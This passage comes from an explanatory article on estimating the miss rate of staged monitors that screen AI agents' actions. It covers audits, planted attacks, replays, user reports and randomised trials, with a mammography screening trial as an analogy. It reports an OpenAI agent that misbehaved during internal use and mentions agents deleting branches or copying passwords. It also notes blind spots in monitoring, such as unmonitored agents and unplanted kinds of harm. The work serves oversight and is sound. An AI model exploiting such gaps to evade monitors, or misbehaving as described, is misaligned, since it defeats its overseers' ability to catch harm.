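|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 times | Never | None |
| 1% | 9,450 | 16 times | 15 | 300 |
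| 5% | 47,250 | 9.8 times | 3 | 60 |
| 10% | 94,500 | 6.7 times | 1.5 | 30 |

The 1 percent audit adds 17 percent to stage 2's workload. If stage 2 is limited to 55,000 runs a day, the developer has to escalate fewer actions to make room for the audit. In the earlier bell-curve example, that would lower stage 1's detection rate from 92 to about 90.5 percent. The developer would miss one or two more harmful actions a day, while the audit would find one that stage 1 was already missing every two weeks, though random checks also have some value as a defence.

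Audits don't have to run before an action takes effect. The developer can run them overnight, when computing may be cheaper, and stop once the estimate of the miss rate is precise enough for the decision at hand.

### Planted cases

A developer can make up for the shortage of harmful actions by planting harmful test cases. With 1,000 planted cases, a detection rate of 93.4 percent has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is more precise than the estimate from a year of the 1 percent audit. The developer can also run both stages on every planted case and, knowing that all of them are harmful, count the ones that both stages miss. An audit by stage 2 can't reveal those misses.

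The weakness is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. Suppose a fifth of real harm is of a kind nobody thought to plant, and stage 1 catches half of that fifth. The true detection rate would then be about 85 percent, and planting more cases of the old kinds would not reveal this.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI). GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how often the attacks reach a human reviewer, even though later filters can discard flagged attacks. The two rates can differ greatly in a cascade, as auto mode's second stage showed. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the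 delay before detection.

Companies should also report what share of their agents' output the monitors cover, because neither audits of cleared actions nor planted cases reveal harm by an agent that runs outside the monitoring system. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test such claims, including whether monitors cover every internal use of the models and whether they would detect a rogue agent.

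### Replays and reports

Developers can also run stage 2 on stored records of past traffic. Replaying one day of cleared actions takes 945,000 runs, the same as 100 days of the 1 percent audit, and would find about as many misses. Replay produces an estimate sooner, but only for that day. It is most useful when a better stage 2 becomes available, since the new model may detect harm that the previous one missed.

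OpenAI did a different kind of replay after it paused internal use of the long-running agent that had split the token. It recreated a small set of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved and reran the agent in them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. But the agent may not misbehave the same way twice, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated environments are imperfect. The test also used only situations where someone had already noticed the misbehaviour, so it couldn't measure how much had gone unnoticed.

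Reports from users and employees have the same limitation. People will probably complain about a deleted branch but may never notice a copied password. Reports therefore give a minimum number of misses, but they can't give a detection rate unless people notice all kinds of harm equally often. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only obvious cases.

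Weaker signals from users can still guide an audit. OpenAI used language models to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. That difference is far too small to justify an alarm, but an audit could sample these conversations more heavily and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The correction is more complicated with several signals, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's method to three screening tests.

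### When the agent changes

Each estimate of the miss rate applies only to the agent and tasks it was measured on. If the developer replaces the agent's model every two months, the 1 percent audit will find about four misses per version. Finding four misses is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 85 to 98 percent.

A new tool that makes harmless actions look suspicious sharply raises the escalation rate, so the change shows up in the logs. A fall in detection doesn't show up there, because the escalation rate depends almost entirely on harmless actions. The developer should therefore rerun the planted cases and reset the threshold after each change. If the monitor uses an activation probe and the model has changed, the new model has to process the planted cases again.

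Between such tests, a random audit is better at detecting a large rise in misses than at measuring the miss rate. Suppose an update raises stage 1's misses from 6.6 to 50 a day. The audit would find three or more misses in about 1 percent of weeks at the old rate and 68 percent at the new one. The developer would probably notice a serious problem within two weeks, long before the audit could estimate the new rate accurately.

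### A randomised trial of staged reading

Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI system helped decide whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The final groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, respectively, according to the ASCO Post.

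The trial measured misses by following up patients and counting *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Many of the missed cancers eventually became apparent, so nobody had to re-examine 100,000 normal mammograms.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
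| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, and the upper bound fell just within that limit. The trial didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. The oncology site ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload.

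The result is encouraging for staged reading, but it isn't evidence that a cheap first stage can safely clear cases alone, because at least one person still read every mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the higher detection rate may have come from this help rather than from how the AI allocated readers. The closest equivalent for agents would be to have one capable model check every action and a second capable model also check the suspicious ones.

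Follow-up can miss cancers too. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The known totals are therefore about 420 with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Some of the difference may be chance, but the group screened without AI probably also had cancers that hadn't yet been found, which would put its real detection rate below 73.8 percent.

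### A trial of an agent monitor

A company could test a cascade in the same way, by randomly assigning some agent sessions to the cascade and others to a monitor that runs stage 2 on every action. It should randomize whole sessions or users rather than individual actions, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next. It would also have to decide in advance how many additional misses it would accept. Investigators who don't know which monitor was running would then have to follow up the cleared sessions in both groups equally thoroughly.

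In the running example, the cascade catches 76 percent of harm and stage 2 alone catches 80 percent. A large company could collect enough data to detect that difference. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 1,700 harmful actions in each group, or 34 days of traffic at a million actions a day. Follow-up would be much harder. Deleted files and broken services come to light by themselves, as interval cancers do, but stolen data might not, so investigators would have to search the cleared sessions for such harm.

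If the company only wants to know the retention, it can run stage 2 silently on every action in a random sample of sessions while the cascade makes the decisions. To measure a retention of 95 percent to within 2 percentage points, it needs about 460 stage 2 detections. Getting that many takes about 5.7 million stage 2 runs, roughly as many as the cascade normally uses in 100 days. Unlike the randomised trial, this comparison can't show whether the cascade lets more harm happen, because stage 2's extra alarms don't stop anything.
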